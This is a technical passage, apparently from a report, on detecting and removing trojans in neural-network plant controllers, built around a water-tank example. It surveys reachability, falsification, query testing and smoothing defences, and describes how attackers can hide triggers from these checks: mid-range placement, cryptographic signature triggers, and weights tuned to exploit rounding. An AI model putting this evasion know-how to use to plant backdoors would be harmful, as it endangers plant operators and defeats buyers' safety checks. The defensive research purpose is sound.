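Modern tools keep more of this information. CROWN-Reach bounds the command between two linear functions of the readings, so terms can cancel. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which use polynomials to describe sets with curved boundaries. For the plant, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models, which combine a polynomial with an interval that covers its error.

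Looseness matters because it can look like a trojan. Suppose the level in the tank changes by 0.005(a − 0.3)/0.7 a second, where a is the valve opening, so that an opening of 0.3 balances the outflow. For simplicity, suppose also that the range of commands is the same at every step. If the tool encloses the command between 0.25 and 0.35, the upper limit on the level rises from 0.5 to 0.61 over 300 seconds, and the proof succeeds. If looseness alone widens the enclosure to between 0 and 0.8, the upper limit reaches 0.9 after 112 seconds, and the tool can't rule out a flood.

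If the box overlaps the trigger region, the enclosure must include a command of 1, and the upper limit reaches 0.9 after 80 seconds. The enclosure covers every point in the box, so the tool can't miss the trigger by sampling the wrong points, however narrow the region is. This holds only if the starting box and the disturbance ranges include the trigger and the plant model is accurate.

Splitting an unproven box shows which explanation is right. If the box is unproven only because the enclosures are loose, the smaller boxes usually become provable, while boxes inside the trigger region don't. Once a box is entirely inside that region, a single simulated rollout from it confirms the flood. If the tool can prove every box that doesn't touch the trigger, repeated halving narrows the three readings to boxes less than 0.02 wide in roughly a hundred runs. If its enclosures are too loose to prove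 any larger box, it needs 125,000 boxes. Covering all six readings this finely would take about 16 billion.

If the plant model includes the cooling effect of the inflow, the tool may correctly prove that the tank never floods, even though the policy still contains the trojan.

### Problem sizes and run times

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes what current tools can handle when the controller is a neural network. Four tools were each run on up to 12 benchmarks, using the same 64-core server. The networks had at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The table gives run times in seconds for successful proofs. "Undecided" means the tool could neither prove nor disprove the requirement, and a dash means the report lists no result.

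| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 20 | Undecided | 67 | 825 |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 30 | 412 | 135 | – |
| Robot navigation, set-based training | 4 | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | Undecided |
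| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Undecided | – | Undecided |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 500 | 227 (smaller starting box) | Undecided | – |

TrojAI's car controllers have 362 to 768 hidden units, which is within the neuron limit. Their lidar readings and the randomly moving blocks would probably be harder to handle than their size.

High dimension is a problem because each variable the tool splits multiplies the number of boxes. To prove the quadrotor requirement, CROWN-Reach split the starting ranges of four variables into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach could prove it only for a starting box one hundredth as wide as the original in each of six variables. Covering the original box with boxes of that size would take a trillion runs of about ten seconds each.

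Long horizons are difficult because each step starts from the previous step's enclosure, including its looseness. The cart and pole needs 500 control steps, and CORA succeeded only with each starting range reduced to 40% of its width. In the docking benchmark, simulated rollouts looked stable while CORA's enclosure grew out of control. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of docking mainly to its nonlinear safety requirement. The tank would need 300 steps for a five-minute rollout at one command a second.

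Many of the starting boxes are also small. In a benchmark for steering a simple vehicle, the starting positions vary by 0.05 and the heading and speed by only 0.01. That may be enough to check a particular manoeuvre, but a trojan search needs to cover the plant's whole operating range, since the trigger could be anywhere in it.

Ordinary faults can be much easier to find. JuliaReach disproved the requirements for the airplane and one of the double-pendulum controllers in two seconds or less by starting every variable at its highest allowed value. Engineers often test such extremes first, so an attacker would do better to put the trigger in the middle of the allowed range.

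The plant model's details can also change the result. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds meets the single-pendulum requirement. The fourth tool, immrax, models the command as changing continuously, and the same controller then violates the requirement.

In the navigation results, set-based training, which adjusts the network using whole sets of inputs instead of single points, cut CORA's run time from 412 seconds to 2.3. A buyer could require the vendor to supply a controller that a tool can verify this easily. A sharp switch at a trigger would widen the enclosure there, so the few boxes that remained unproven would be worth inspecting. Nobody appears to have tested this idea on trojans, and a trojan-free controller may also need to switch sharply.

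### RampoNN

Falsification can waste simulations on behaviour that a rough enclosure would prove safe, so *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) first uses reachability analysis to discard safe behaviour. The controllers it analyses are ordinary programs with if-then branches. A program with k branches can take kᴴ paths over H control steps, which is about a million for four branches and ten steps.

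RampoNN first uses a solver to find the range of commands that each branch can produce. It then arranges the possible sequences of branches in a tree. One neural network predicts how the plant responds, and another computes the robustness of the STL requirement. RampoNN bounds the combined output of the two networks to get limits on the robustness for a whole group of paths. If the lower limit is above zero, it discards the group as safe. It passes uncertain paths to S-TaLiRo, an existing falsification tool.

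This works only if the enclosures are reasonably tight. Tsujio and colleagues therefore use Bernstein polynomials as activation functions instead of the more common ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. For engine models with five layers of 2,048 units, the enclosure had about 20 times the volume found by random sampling when the network used Bernstein polynomials, and about 18,700 times when it used ReLU. The figure of 20 comes from the paper's table, which gives an excess of 1,901%, but the paper's text gives an excess of only 19%.

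RampoNN was tested on a water tank with one state variable and on a car engine with more than ten. The tank level had to stay at or below 8 for 30 seconds, and the car had to keep either its speed below 100 mph or its engine below 4,300 rpm. The horizon varied from two to ten steps, and each run had a three-hour limit.

| Method | Violations found |
|---|---|
| S-TaLiRo alone | None of those deep in the tree before the time limit |
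| RampoNN with ReLU networks | None before the time limit, because it discarded almost nothing |
| Rampo with S-TaLiRo, an earlier tree search without reachability | A few |
| RampoNN | The most, including engine violations at ten steps that no other method found |

A chart in the paper shows the number of violations, but the text doesn't give the figures. Tsujio and colleagues report that RampoNN speeds up the search by up to 98.27%. If this means a reduction in running time, the largest speedup was about 58-fold.

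They also used RampoNN to repair an engine controller. It found a violation in the first version in 40 seconds. The correction introduced a new fault, and RampoNN found a violation in that version in 64 seconds. It found none in the third version after 17 minutes.

RampoNN would probably be good at finding a trojan written as a branch in such a program. A line that checked the tank's three bands and opened the valve would be a separate branch, and the solver would find its command range even if the condition rarely occurred. A neural controller has no list of branches. Each ReLU unit is on or off for a given input, so a network with 362 of them could have up to 2³⁶² combinations, and nothing marks the ones that belong to a trojan. An inspector could group inputs into boxes instead of branches, but would face the same problems with loose bounds and high dimension as with other reachability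 tools.

### Applying the tools to trojaned controllers

No published study seems to have tested falsification or reachability tools on deliberately trojaned controllers, so we can only infer their value for finding trojans from how they work and how they perform on ordinary faults. Falsification would probably find trojans that have broad triggers or affect robustness gradually, and reachability analysis could probably find trojans with narrower triggers in small systems.

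*Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Younesi, Lucia and Youssef, 2026) describes a suitable test case, in which a small trojan network is embedded alongside the main network in a wheeled robot's controller. The trojan stays dormant until the robot's position, heading and goal meet a very specific condition, and then corrupts the wheel-speed commands. The paper demonstrates two attack scenarios in simulation. Because the trigger depends on only a few continuous quantities, researchers could give the tools the full range of positions and goals, without revealing the trigger, and measure how often each tool finds it. They would also need to run the tools on clean controllers for the same robot, to count how many boxes remain unproven when there is no trojan.

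## Why a verified safety property does not rule out a trojan

A proof that a controller keeps its plant safe does not show that the controller is free of trojans, because the proof covers only the property, the conditions and the program that its author specified.

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the usual form of a safety property for a network on its own: if the input is in one set, the output is in another. For a controller, as *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains, the specification concerns the states of a plant model. A closed-loop proof therefore involves a set X of starting states, a plant model f, a number of steps T, a network N and a property P. It establishes that

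for every x₀ in X, if xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, N(xₖ)) for k = 0, …, T − 1, then the states x₀, …, x_T satisfy P.

For the tank, X might contain all levels from 0.4 to 0.6, T might be 300 one-second steps, and P might require the level to stay between 0.1 and 0.9. To conclude that the controller has no harmful trojan, the buyer also needs five premises:

1. Any harm that a trojan could do would violate P.
2. The proof covers the conditions that make up the trigger.
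3. The real plant behaves as f predicts.
4. The harm occurs within T steps.
5. The program that runs the plant gives the same commands as N.

An attacker needs only one of these to be false.

### Harm that the property leaves out

Suppose that on hot days, a trojan adds 0.1 to the normal valve opening whenever the level is below 0.5 and subtracts 0.1 whenever it is above. The valve then moves between about 0.4 and 0.2 every second, while the level changes by only about 0.0007. A valve rated for a million movements would wear out in 278 hours, or 28 hot days if the trojan is active for ten hours a day. P holds the whole time because it limits only the level. Once the valve jams, f no longer describes the plant, and the tank may flood even though P was verified.

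The owner can add a limit on valve movement to P, but someone has to think of each such harm in advance. Other harms might include wasted energy or pressure surges in the supply pipe. If the vendor supplied the proof, an attacker working for the vendor knows exactly what P leaves out.

### Triggers outside the proof's conditions

If the verifier fixes the outdoor temperature at 0.5 to save computing time, the proof can be correct and still not cover the tank's original trigger, which needs a hot day.

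One benchmark in *Closing the Loop* (2026) suggests that a safety proof may cover only a small part of a network's behavior. In its first pass over a simulated unicycle with a 500-neuron controller, the verifier found only seven neurons that could be either on or off. If the other 493 never switched, the controller used at most 128 different linear formulas in the states covered. A trojan that needed some of those 493 neurons to switch would have to be triggered in other states, where the proof doesn't apply.

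The formula above also assumes that N receives the true state. An attacker who alters sensor data can send readings that match no state in the proof. Cameras raise a similar problem. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes earlier work that replaced a real perception system with a generative model that produces an artificial image for each state. A proof that uses this model covers only the images the model can produce, and a trigger painted on the floor is unlikely to appear in them.

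Letting every reading take any value at every step would cover all of these triggers, but no controller could pass verification, because a false level reading can make any controller flood the tank. A more practical choice is to let the temperatures and pressure vary freely and trust the level sensor, but the proof then depends on nobody tampering with that sensor.

### A plant that differs from the model

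A proof that the tank never floods may depend on cold inflow moving the liquid temperature out of the original trigger's band in time. In a heatwave, the sun may warm the supply pipe enough to keep the temperature in that band, and the real tank then overflows.

The owner can prove P for a range of plant models instead, for example with any inflow temperature from 0.2 to 0.8. This makes the enclosures looser, which is a problem because the plant was already the main source of looseness in the benchmarks in *Closing the Loop*. Comparing f with the plant's logs helps set the range, but the logs don't include conditions that haven't occurred yet. Like the simulator, f should not come from the vendor.

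### Harm after the last step

A trojan that holds the valve at 0.4, where 0.3 would balance the outflow, raises the level by about 0.0007 a second. From 0.5, the level reaches 0.71 after 300 seconds, passes 0.9 after 560 and overflows after 700. A proof with T = 300 still succeeds, because even from 0.6, the highest starting level in X, the level only reaches 0.81 in that time.

Engineers can remove the time limit with an invariant set, which is a set S of safe states that the plant never leaves once inside. The tool only has to prove that f(x, N(x)) is in S for every x in S, because the same argument then applies to every later step. For the tank, S could contain every state with a level from 0.1 to 0.9, at any temperature and pressure. The slow trojan fails this test, because at a level of 0.9 it still holds the valve at 0.4 and the level rises to 0.9007. If the controller remembers earlier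 readings, the states in S must include that memory too.

### A program that differs from the verified network

Even if the installed file is identical to the verified one, the same weights can produce different commands on different machines because of rounding.

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers usually run it in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation to about seven significant digits. Manino and colleagues illustrate the difference with the function x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases as x increases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to 0.93749994. Rounding also depends on the order of operations, so (a + b) + c may give a different result from a + (b + c). *TAO* (2025) notes that deployed software varies this order, so the same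 weights can give slightly different outputs from one run to the next.

These rounding errors hardly matter in an honestly trained tank controller. If rounding changes the valve opening by a ten-millionth, a margin of 0.01 in the level is more than enough for the proof to hold. The errors matter more when an attacker chooses the weights, and an inspector looking for trojans has to assume that one did.

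Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that verifiers that ignore rounding can certify false claims about image classifiers. They found such errors in ordinary pretrained networks and could induce them more easily when they also chose the weights and architecture. They point out that this second case is practical, since someone might accept an untrusted network because it passed verification. A year later, *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* showed that an attacker can exploit rounding in a complete verifier, which in theory gives exact answers, to build networks whose actual robustness differs from the computed result.

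An attacker can choose weights whose rounding errors make a robustness certificate false, as Murray (2026) showed in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. The certifier used exact arithmetic and assumed that the network did too. For three naturally trained image classifiers, a search at the standard perturbation sizes found no false certificates. Murray then altered the weights to enlarge the rounding errors, which reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. This time the search found that 0.25%, 2.5% and 7.9% of the three networks' certificates were false, and it may have missed others. In the first network, the alteration made the rounding errors about a million times larger. A similar change to a controller could turn an error of a ten-millionth in the valve opening into one of 0.1.

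Verifiers can now account for rounding in several ways, though none is a complete solution for controllers:

- **Adding a rounding margin.** Murray calculates how far rounding could move a classifier's outputs and requires the certificate to allow for that as well. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the search had refuted, and it takes milliseconds per input. It doesn't cover tanh, an activation function that many continuous controllers use.
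- **Verifying the code.** General software verifiers can analyse the program that actually runs. Manino and colleagues tried eight of them on 912 pieces of neural-network code. On average, the tools gave the right verdict in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%, and they couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time.
- **Using whole numbers.** Jia and Rinard suggest quantised networks, which replace floating-point values with integers. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) lists verification tools for these networks. The owner must verify the quantised network itself, because quantising changes the commands.
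- **Fixing the order of operations.** Software libraries that always calculate in the same order make the results repeatable, but *TAO* says they cost speed and engineering effort.

### Bounding the distance from a trusted controller

A defender of formal proofs has a good reply to most of these objections, which is to prove something about the commands instead of the plant. Let κ be a trusted control law and D the set of all readings that the sensors can report. The new property is

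‖N(o) − κ(o)‖ ≤ γ for every o in D.

Any trojan that moves a command more than γ away from κ breaks this property, however narrow its trigger. No trigger can lie outside D, and the property doesn't involve a plant model or a time limit. But it requires the deployed program to match N and, in this simple form, the controller to have no memory.

Suppose the tank's old controller sets the valve to 0.3 − 7(h − 0.5), limited to between 0 and 1, where h is the level. At a level of 0.5 it opens the valve to 0.3, while the original trojan opens it to 1. The difference is 0.7, so a bound of 0.1 on the difference rules out that trojan. The same bound rules out holding the valve at 0.4, because the old controller closes it to 0.16 once the level reaches 0.52.

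Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, show how to compute the largest deviation exactly for networks of ReLU units. The solver works as follows:

1. Give each ReLU unit a variable β, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off.
2. Let every β take any value from 0 to 1. This makes the problem much easier, and its solution is an upper limit on the true deviation.
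3. Fix one β at 0 and then at 1, and solve both versions.
4. Discard any version whose upper limit is below the largest deviation already found. Keep splitting the rest until none remain.

The solver also returns the readings that produce the largest deviation. For the trojaned tank controller, these would probably lie in the trigger region, so the failed proof would reveal the trigger.

In one of their examples, κ was a model predictive controller, which chooses each command by optimising a forecast of the plant. It controlled a power converter with two state variables, current and voltage. Schwan and colleagues designed κ to withstand any disturbance of up to 0.1 in its command, then trained a network with two layers of 50 units to imitate it. The network's command never differed from κ's by more than 0.073. This was within the 0.1 limit, which proved the closed loop stable in the model.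 A simple linear law took over close to the operating point.

### What the bound costs

A buyer who wants a faster copy of a controller that already works well loses little by requiring a tight bound. Schwan and colleagues cite a case where a precomputed model predictive controller took 12.9 milliseconds per command and 518 kB of memory, while a network that approximated it took 1.5 milliseconds and 17 kB.

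This drawback is much greater when the network is supposed to improve on the old controller. Suppose the owner wants it to fill the tank at night, when electricity is cheap, by opening the valve up to 0.5 wider than before. A bound of 0.1 is too tight for this, and a bound of 0.5 would also let a trojan flood the tank by holding the valve half open when the old controller would have shut it. Any bound above 0.3 has this problem, since an opening of 0.3 balances the outflow.

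Even an imitation without a trojan can deviate a lot in places. In another converter example, where the command ranges from 0 to 1, Schwan and colleagues found a largest error of 0.24, near the edge of the allowed voltage range. They proved that controller stable by a different method. A uniform bound loose enough to accept that controller would also accept a trojan that deviated by 0.24 anywhere else.

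Verification can take a lot of computation even for tiny networks. In *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, Sosnin and Tsay (2024) trained 200 controllers with 60 units each for a plant with four state variables. They compared several ways of preparing the problem, limiting each solver run to one hour. The table gives the range of results across those methods.

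| Problem | Solved, six layers of 10 units | Solved, one layer of 60 units |
|---|---|---|
| Largest deviation from the model predictive controller | 63–73 of 100 | 19–25 of 100 |
| Furthest state reachable in one direction after four steps | 73–100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

Sosnin and Tsay suggest that most of the difficulty in the first problem came from representing the model predictive controller, not the network, so a simple κ such as the tank's should be easier. But in the worst case, solving time grows exponentially with the number of units, and even the smallest TrojAI car controllers have 362 units. If the solver runs out of time, its result may still be useful, because the proof needs only an upper limit on the deviation that is below γ, not the exact deviation.

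If κ runs quickly enough on the plant's own computer, the owner can skip the proof and instead limit each of the network's commands to within γ of κ's. This reduces performance by the same amount but takes no solving time.

### What smaller deviations can still do

The valve-wearing trojan changes the command by exactly 0.1, so it satisfies a bound of 0.1. But a constant error of that size would barely affect the tank, because the old controller's correction would settle the level at about 0.514.

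Small deviations can be more dangerous in plants that vibrate. At resonance, a lightly damped system responds to a repeated push about 1/(2ζ) times as strongly as to the same push applied steadily, where ζ is the damping ratio. For ζ = 0.01, that factor is 50. The bound in Schwan and colleagues' converter example accounts for this amplification within its linear model, because κ tolerates any pattern of disturbances up to 0.1. An owner who picks γ only because the network meets it does not have that assurance.

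The owner could also limit how sharply the deviation changes as the readings change, which would help prevent rapid valve movements. But networks without a trojan may fail this test too. When Schwan and colleagues tried an earlier stability method that needs such a limit, their networks generally exceeded it by orders of magnitude.

### Whether the trojan itself matters

One can argue that the owner should care about harm, not about whether a trojan is present. A safety proof rules out floods caused by either poor training or sabotage. On this view, a planted behaviour that can't do damage is no reason to reject a useful product.

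This argument is convincing when the owner can list everything the controller could damage. For the tank, the list might contain only flooding, running dry and valve wear. A safety proof is then enough if it covers all three without a time limit, for every reading an attacker could cause and every plausible version of the plant, with a margin for rounding. A chemical works with 40 valves is harder because the damage may depend on combinations that nobody has considered. An attacker who knows which harms the proof covers can then look for one it does not cover.

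A harmless trojan can also become dangerous when the plant changes. If the owner fits a larger valve, a brief opening that used to raise the level by 0.05 may now flood the tank. Repeating the proof after every such change would catch this, but people may forget to repeat it.

The strongest reason to care about the trojan itself is what it reveals about the supplier. An owner who finds an accidental fault can ask the supplier to correct it, but an owner who finds sabotage also has to suspect the supplier's other controllers, including those at plants where nobody has proved a safety property.

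## Testing a vendor's controller by queries alone

With query-only, or black-box, access, a buyer can send readings to a controller and record its commands, but can't see its weights. A buyer with a simulator can also connect the controller to a simulated plant and run the closed loop. Without a simulator, the buyer has only a table of readings and commands, which doesn't show whether a strange command would do any harm. If the controller's commands depend on earlier readings, the buyer also needs a way to reset it, because otherwise earlier queries may affect its response to a new one.

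### What queries can replace

Weight analysis, activation analysis and reachability analysis all need access to the network itself. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen et al.) compares nine trojan defences, six of which need the model's parameters. A buyer without the weights can still test the controller on random inputs, use earlier outputs to choose new inputs, as falsification tools do, or run whole rollouts.

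Trigger inversion also remains possible, though it takes many more evaluations. The buyer can estimate each slope from two queries:

∂π/∂oᵢ ≈ [π(o + h eᵢ) − π(o − h eᵢ)] / 2h,

where eᵢ changes only reading i and h is a small step. The command search on the tank adjusts six replacement values and six mask values, so each gradient takes 24 queries instead of one backward pass. The 500,000 network evaluations in the earlier example become 12 million queries. For a controller with 160 readings, they become 320 million.

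Rounding can spoil these estimates. If the program rounds the valve opening to the nearest 0.01, a step of 0.001 will often show no change, while a much larger step may jump over a trigger band 0.02 wide. The return search doesn't have this problem because it doesn't use the network's gradients, so it takes no more work when the program is sealed.

### How many random tests it takes

Let p be the share of the input space that the trigger region fills. One uniformly random test misses the region with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a chance c of at least one hit, the buyer needs

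n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln(1 − c) / p,

because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For a 95% chance, −ln 0.05 is about 3, so the buyer needs about 3/p tests.

The tank's trigger requires three readings to fall in bands 0.02 wide, so the buyer needs about 374,000 tests. If the three bands were 0.05 wide, p would be 0.05³ = 0.000125, and 24,000 tests would be enough. If the trigger needed all six readings in bands that wide, p would be 0.05⁶, or about 16 in a billion, and the buyer would need 190 million tests. The buyer doesn't need to know which three readings matter, because every test varies all six.

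These figures include every hit, whether or not the buyer would recognise it. If the buyer can tell that a fully open valve is wrong only when the level is above 0.5, half of the hits go unnoticed and the buyer needs twice as many tests.

The time this takes depends on how fast the program answers. The table compares a program that accepts 1,000 queries a second with a sealed device that runs only in real time, at one reading a second. The two random-query rows and the rollout row use bands 0.05 wide and a 95% chance of a hit.

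| Test on the tank controller | Queries | At 1,000 a second | At one a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random queries, three-reading trigger | 24,000 | 24 seconds | 6.7 hours |
| Random 300-step rollouts, same trigger | 7.2 million | 2 hours | 83 days |
| Return search | 10 million | 2.8 hours | 116 days |
| Command search with estimated gradients | 12 million | 3.3 hours | 139 days |
| Random queries, six-reading trigger | 190 million | 53 hours | 6 years |

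Rollouts take so many more queries because the weather and supply pressure hardly change within five minutes, so a 300-step rollout tests only about one combination of the three trigger readings. It also shows whether the tank floods.

### Why uniform tests are the wrong yardstick

The calculation treats all combinations of readings as equally important, but some occur every day in a plant and others never do. Two towns could have the same tank and the same trojan, with a trigger region that fills eight millionths of the input space. In one town, supply pressure falls to 0.31 on hot afternoons because people water their gardens, and the plant spends a minute in the trigger region on each of 30 days a year, or 57 seconds in every million. In the other, a booster pump keeps the pressure above 0.4, so the plant never enters the region unless someone throttles the supply line.

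The buyer could instead test on logged readings, which reflect how often the plant visits each state. If n independent observations contain no triggered reading, the same formula shows with 95% confidence that the plant spends less than 3/n of its time in the trigger region. Consecutive readings are almost identical, and a year contains at most 365 independent days of weather. With n = 365, the limit is about 0.8% of days, or three days a year. Treating a year of one-per-second readings as independent would wrongly lower the limit to one in ten million. This test also doesn't protect against an attacker who can throttle the supply line.

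A reasonable compromise is to draw half the tests from the logs and half uniformly from all possible sensor readings. To find a particular trigger, this mixture needs at most twice as many tests as the better source for that trigger would need alone.

### Black-box detectors tested on policies

Plan2Cleanse treats the trigger as a sequence of moves by an opponent and searches a tree of possible sequences in a simulator for those that reduce the agent's return. It then replays each candidate to confirm the effect. Chen and colleagues report a detection success rate above 99% for a simulated humanoid robot, and an improvement of more than 61 percentage points in a simulated mobile-phone network with stealthy triggers. They try to use as few simulator rollouts as possible. They count any sequence that leads to a low return as a valid trigger, but a good opponent can also beat a clean agent,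 so a buyer would still need to know how clean agents score.

Other detectors try to recognise when a trojan has been triggered. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, to the suspect agent's observations and actions in a clean environment. It then scores each new step by the model's uncertainty about it. Across seven games, the average AUC was 0.856 for triggers placed in the agent's observations and 0.859 for triggers made of an opponent's moves. If the scores for clean and triggered steps were normally distributed with equal variance, a detector with these AUCs would catch about 45% of triggered steps at a 5% false-alarm rate.

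Their results for what they call hard-coded trojans are more relevant to sealed programs. PolicyGuard's AUC was 0.868 and 0.878 for the two kinds of trigger, while Neural Cleanse and PolicyCleanse scored close to 0.5, no better than guessing. Presumably these trojans switch on abruptly, so an optimiser has no gradual change to follow.

PolicyGuard needs enough clean data to cover the rarest legitimate condition. In the variance bound that Guo and Huang use, uncertainty about a step falls roughly in proportion to the number of very similar steps recorded, so a tank refill that nobody recorded would look as suspicious as a trojan. The method can flag a trojan only if a test activates it, so it doesn't reduce the number of tests needed to hit the trigger.

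*BehaviorGuard* (2026) reports that trojaned policies tend to shift the distribution of actions, mostly in the tails, even on inputs without the trigger. If this held for valve commands, a buyer could find signs of a trojan without hitting the trigger. But the method doesn't yet cover continuous actions, some trojans cause no detectable shift, and an attacker can make the shift small. Vyas and colleagues, who planted trojans by editing weights, show that smaller coefficients on the planted path make any change in performance on clean inputs harder to detect.

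### A trojan that no practical number of queries can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that an attacker can add a trojan to any model so that no efficient tester with query access can tell the result from the original. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes their existence as the minimal cryptographic assumption.

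The construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the secret key, producing a valid signature is infeasible. The trojaned model treats its input as a message w, one bit y that carries the attacker's order, and a possible signature σ:

- π′(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)
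- π′(w, y, σ) = π(w, y, σ) otherwise

The output lies between −1 and 1, so the attacker can force it to either extreme. To trigger the trojan, the attacker leaves w unchanged, sets y, and writes the signature into σ.

Finding an input on which π′ and π disagree requires forging a signature. If forgery is infeasible, the two models give the same answer to every query the tester can construct. For a tester whose running time is polynomial in the signature length n, the advantage over guessing shrinks faster than any power of 1/n.

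A simpler version in the same paper, which replaces the signature with n yes-or-no checks, shows how this relates to the coverage formula. A random input passes all the checks with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With n = 64, a 95% chance of a hit takes about 5.5 × 10¹⁹ tests, or 1.7 billion years at 1,000 tests a second. However, someone who sees enough triggered inputs can work out the checks in this version. With signatures, an operator who records an attack can replay the recorded inputs but can't construct new ones.

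### What carries over to controllers

The proof covers models with real-valued outputs, so it applies to controllers that issue continuous commands. It is harder to apply to controllers with few sensor readings, because Goldwasser and colleagues require the input to be longer than the signature. Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, produces 512-bit signatures, but six 12-bit sensors supply only 72 bits, most of which also carry information the controller needs. If the attacker could use only the last four bits of each reading, the secret would be 24 bits long, and about 50 million random queries would have a 95% chance of finding it.

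A controller with 160 such readings has 640 low-order bits, which is enough for a signature, and a camera image has far more. Even the tank controller may be exposed if its program accepts 64-bit numbers, because most of their digits are far below the sensors' precision. The owner can prevent this by rounding every reading to the sensor's real precision before the program receives it.

An attacker can't control the weather precisely enough to make the last digits of the readings form a valid signature, so this trojan requires access to the data between the sensors and the controller. Noise added after the attacker inserts the signature can also corrupt it. If the noise flips each bit with a probability of 1%, all 512 bits remain correct in only 0.6% of observations. Error-correcting codes would help, but they require more bits.

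The closed loop makes this harder still, because the message w changes as the plant moves and the attacker needs a fresh signature for every step. An attacker with that much control over the data could flood the tank without a trojan, by falsifying the level reading. The trojan adds concealment, because the logged readings would be plausible and altered only in their last digits.

Ordinary poisoning can't plant such a trojan. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* proves that if the trigger condition enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, training amounts to learning that condition from examples. A condition that is too hard to learn therefore can't be planted this way. Experiments on four language models were consistent with this. Both the attack and its reconstruction succeeded when the secret was learnable and stayed at chance when it was cryptographically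 hard.

However, a malicious vendor can insert the signature check without training, either by writing it into the weights by hand or, in a sealed program, by adding a few lines of ordinary code beside the network.

### Removing a trojan without finding it

An owner who can't rule out such a trojan can still put a protective layer around the controller. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one called smoothing. The layer makes several copies of each observation, adds random noise to each copy, queries the controller on them, and uses the average command.

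Smoothing works well against the tank's trigger. Suppose the noise moves each reading by up to 0.05 in either direction. Even at the centre of the trigger region, a noisy copy has only a 0.2³ = 0.008 probability of falling within all three bands. The average opening rises from 0.3 to about 0.306, which is harmless.

The attacker could widen the trigger. A valve opening of 0.3 balances the outflow, and the copies that miss the trigger still close the valve as the level rises, so the tank floods only if more than 30% of the copies set off the trojan. A three-reading trigger wide enough to do this fills at least 0.3 × 0.1³ = 0.0003 of the input space, unless it lies at the edge of the range, and 10,000 random tests have a 95% chance of hitting it. A trigger that uses all six readings would take about 10 million tests. With 160 readings, the number of tests becomes impossibly large, so combining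 smoothing with random testing protects only small controllers. More noise also makes the commands less accurate.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out that an attacker can corrupt a model's answers all around a chosen input. Their method therefore queries points spread over the whole input space. To find a clean command for an observation x*, it does the following:

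1. Choose a point x uniformly at random and draw the line from x* through x.
2. Choose a second point x′ on that line, with probabilities set so that x′ is also uniformly distributed over the input space.
3. Query the controller at both points and extend the straight line through the two commands back to x*.
4. Repeat this several times and take the median.

Even if the attacker controls x*, neither query is more likely to hit the trigger. On the tank, at least one of the two queries hits the trigger about 16 times in a million, and the median discards the result. A signature trigger fails too, because random points don't contain valid signatures. The number of queries per command depends on the confidence the owner wants, not on the number of readings.

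The guarantee holds only if the function that the controller should have learned is almost linear over a bounded convex set of inputs, and the controller is accurate on nearly all of that set under uniform sampling. Recovering the clean command to within δ requires the commands at nearly all points to be within δ/(20n) of a linear function, where n is now the number of readings. For the tank with δ = 0.05, this tolerance is about 0.0004. The tank's old control law is linear only for levels between 0.4 and about 0.54, and outside that range the valve is fully open or shut. An owner could apply the method within that range, but the old law would work just as well there.

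A version for polynomials of degree d needs about d times as many queries, but the error can grow by a factor on the order of (nd²)^d. For a cubic in six readings, that factor is more than 150,000, ignoring constants. Another version removes trojans from the whole model at once, but it applies only to inputs that take two values. In the basic linear method, the attacker can still choose the command within the margin δ, which could leave a small steady bias in the valve.

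The need for uniform accuracy is probably the biggest practical problem, because training rarely covers the whole input space. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show that no method of this kind can work for every function while using fewer resources than training a new model. If the correct commands follow no pattern, queries at other points give no information about the correct command at x*.

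### What to ask the vendor for

The weights are the most valuable thing a buyer can ask for. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the signature check remains explicit in the weights, where an inspector can easily find it. The buyer should request the network as a plain list of layers and weights and run it with independent software, so that the vendor's program cannot add its own code. With the weights, each gradient in the command search again takes only one backward pass, and the buyer can also try reachability analysis.

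Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also built trojans that stay undetectable even to an inspector who has the weights and the training data. But *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that this result covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. A later extension to arbitrary networks relies on a form of program obfuscation that is still impractical. Most industrial controllers would fall outside their 2022 proof, though an inspector could still miss a trojan in one.

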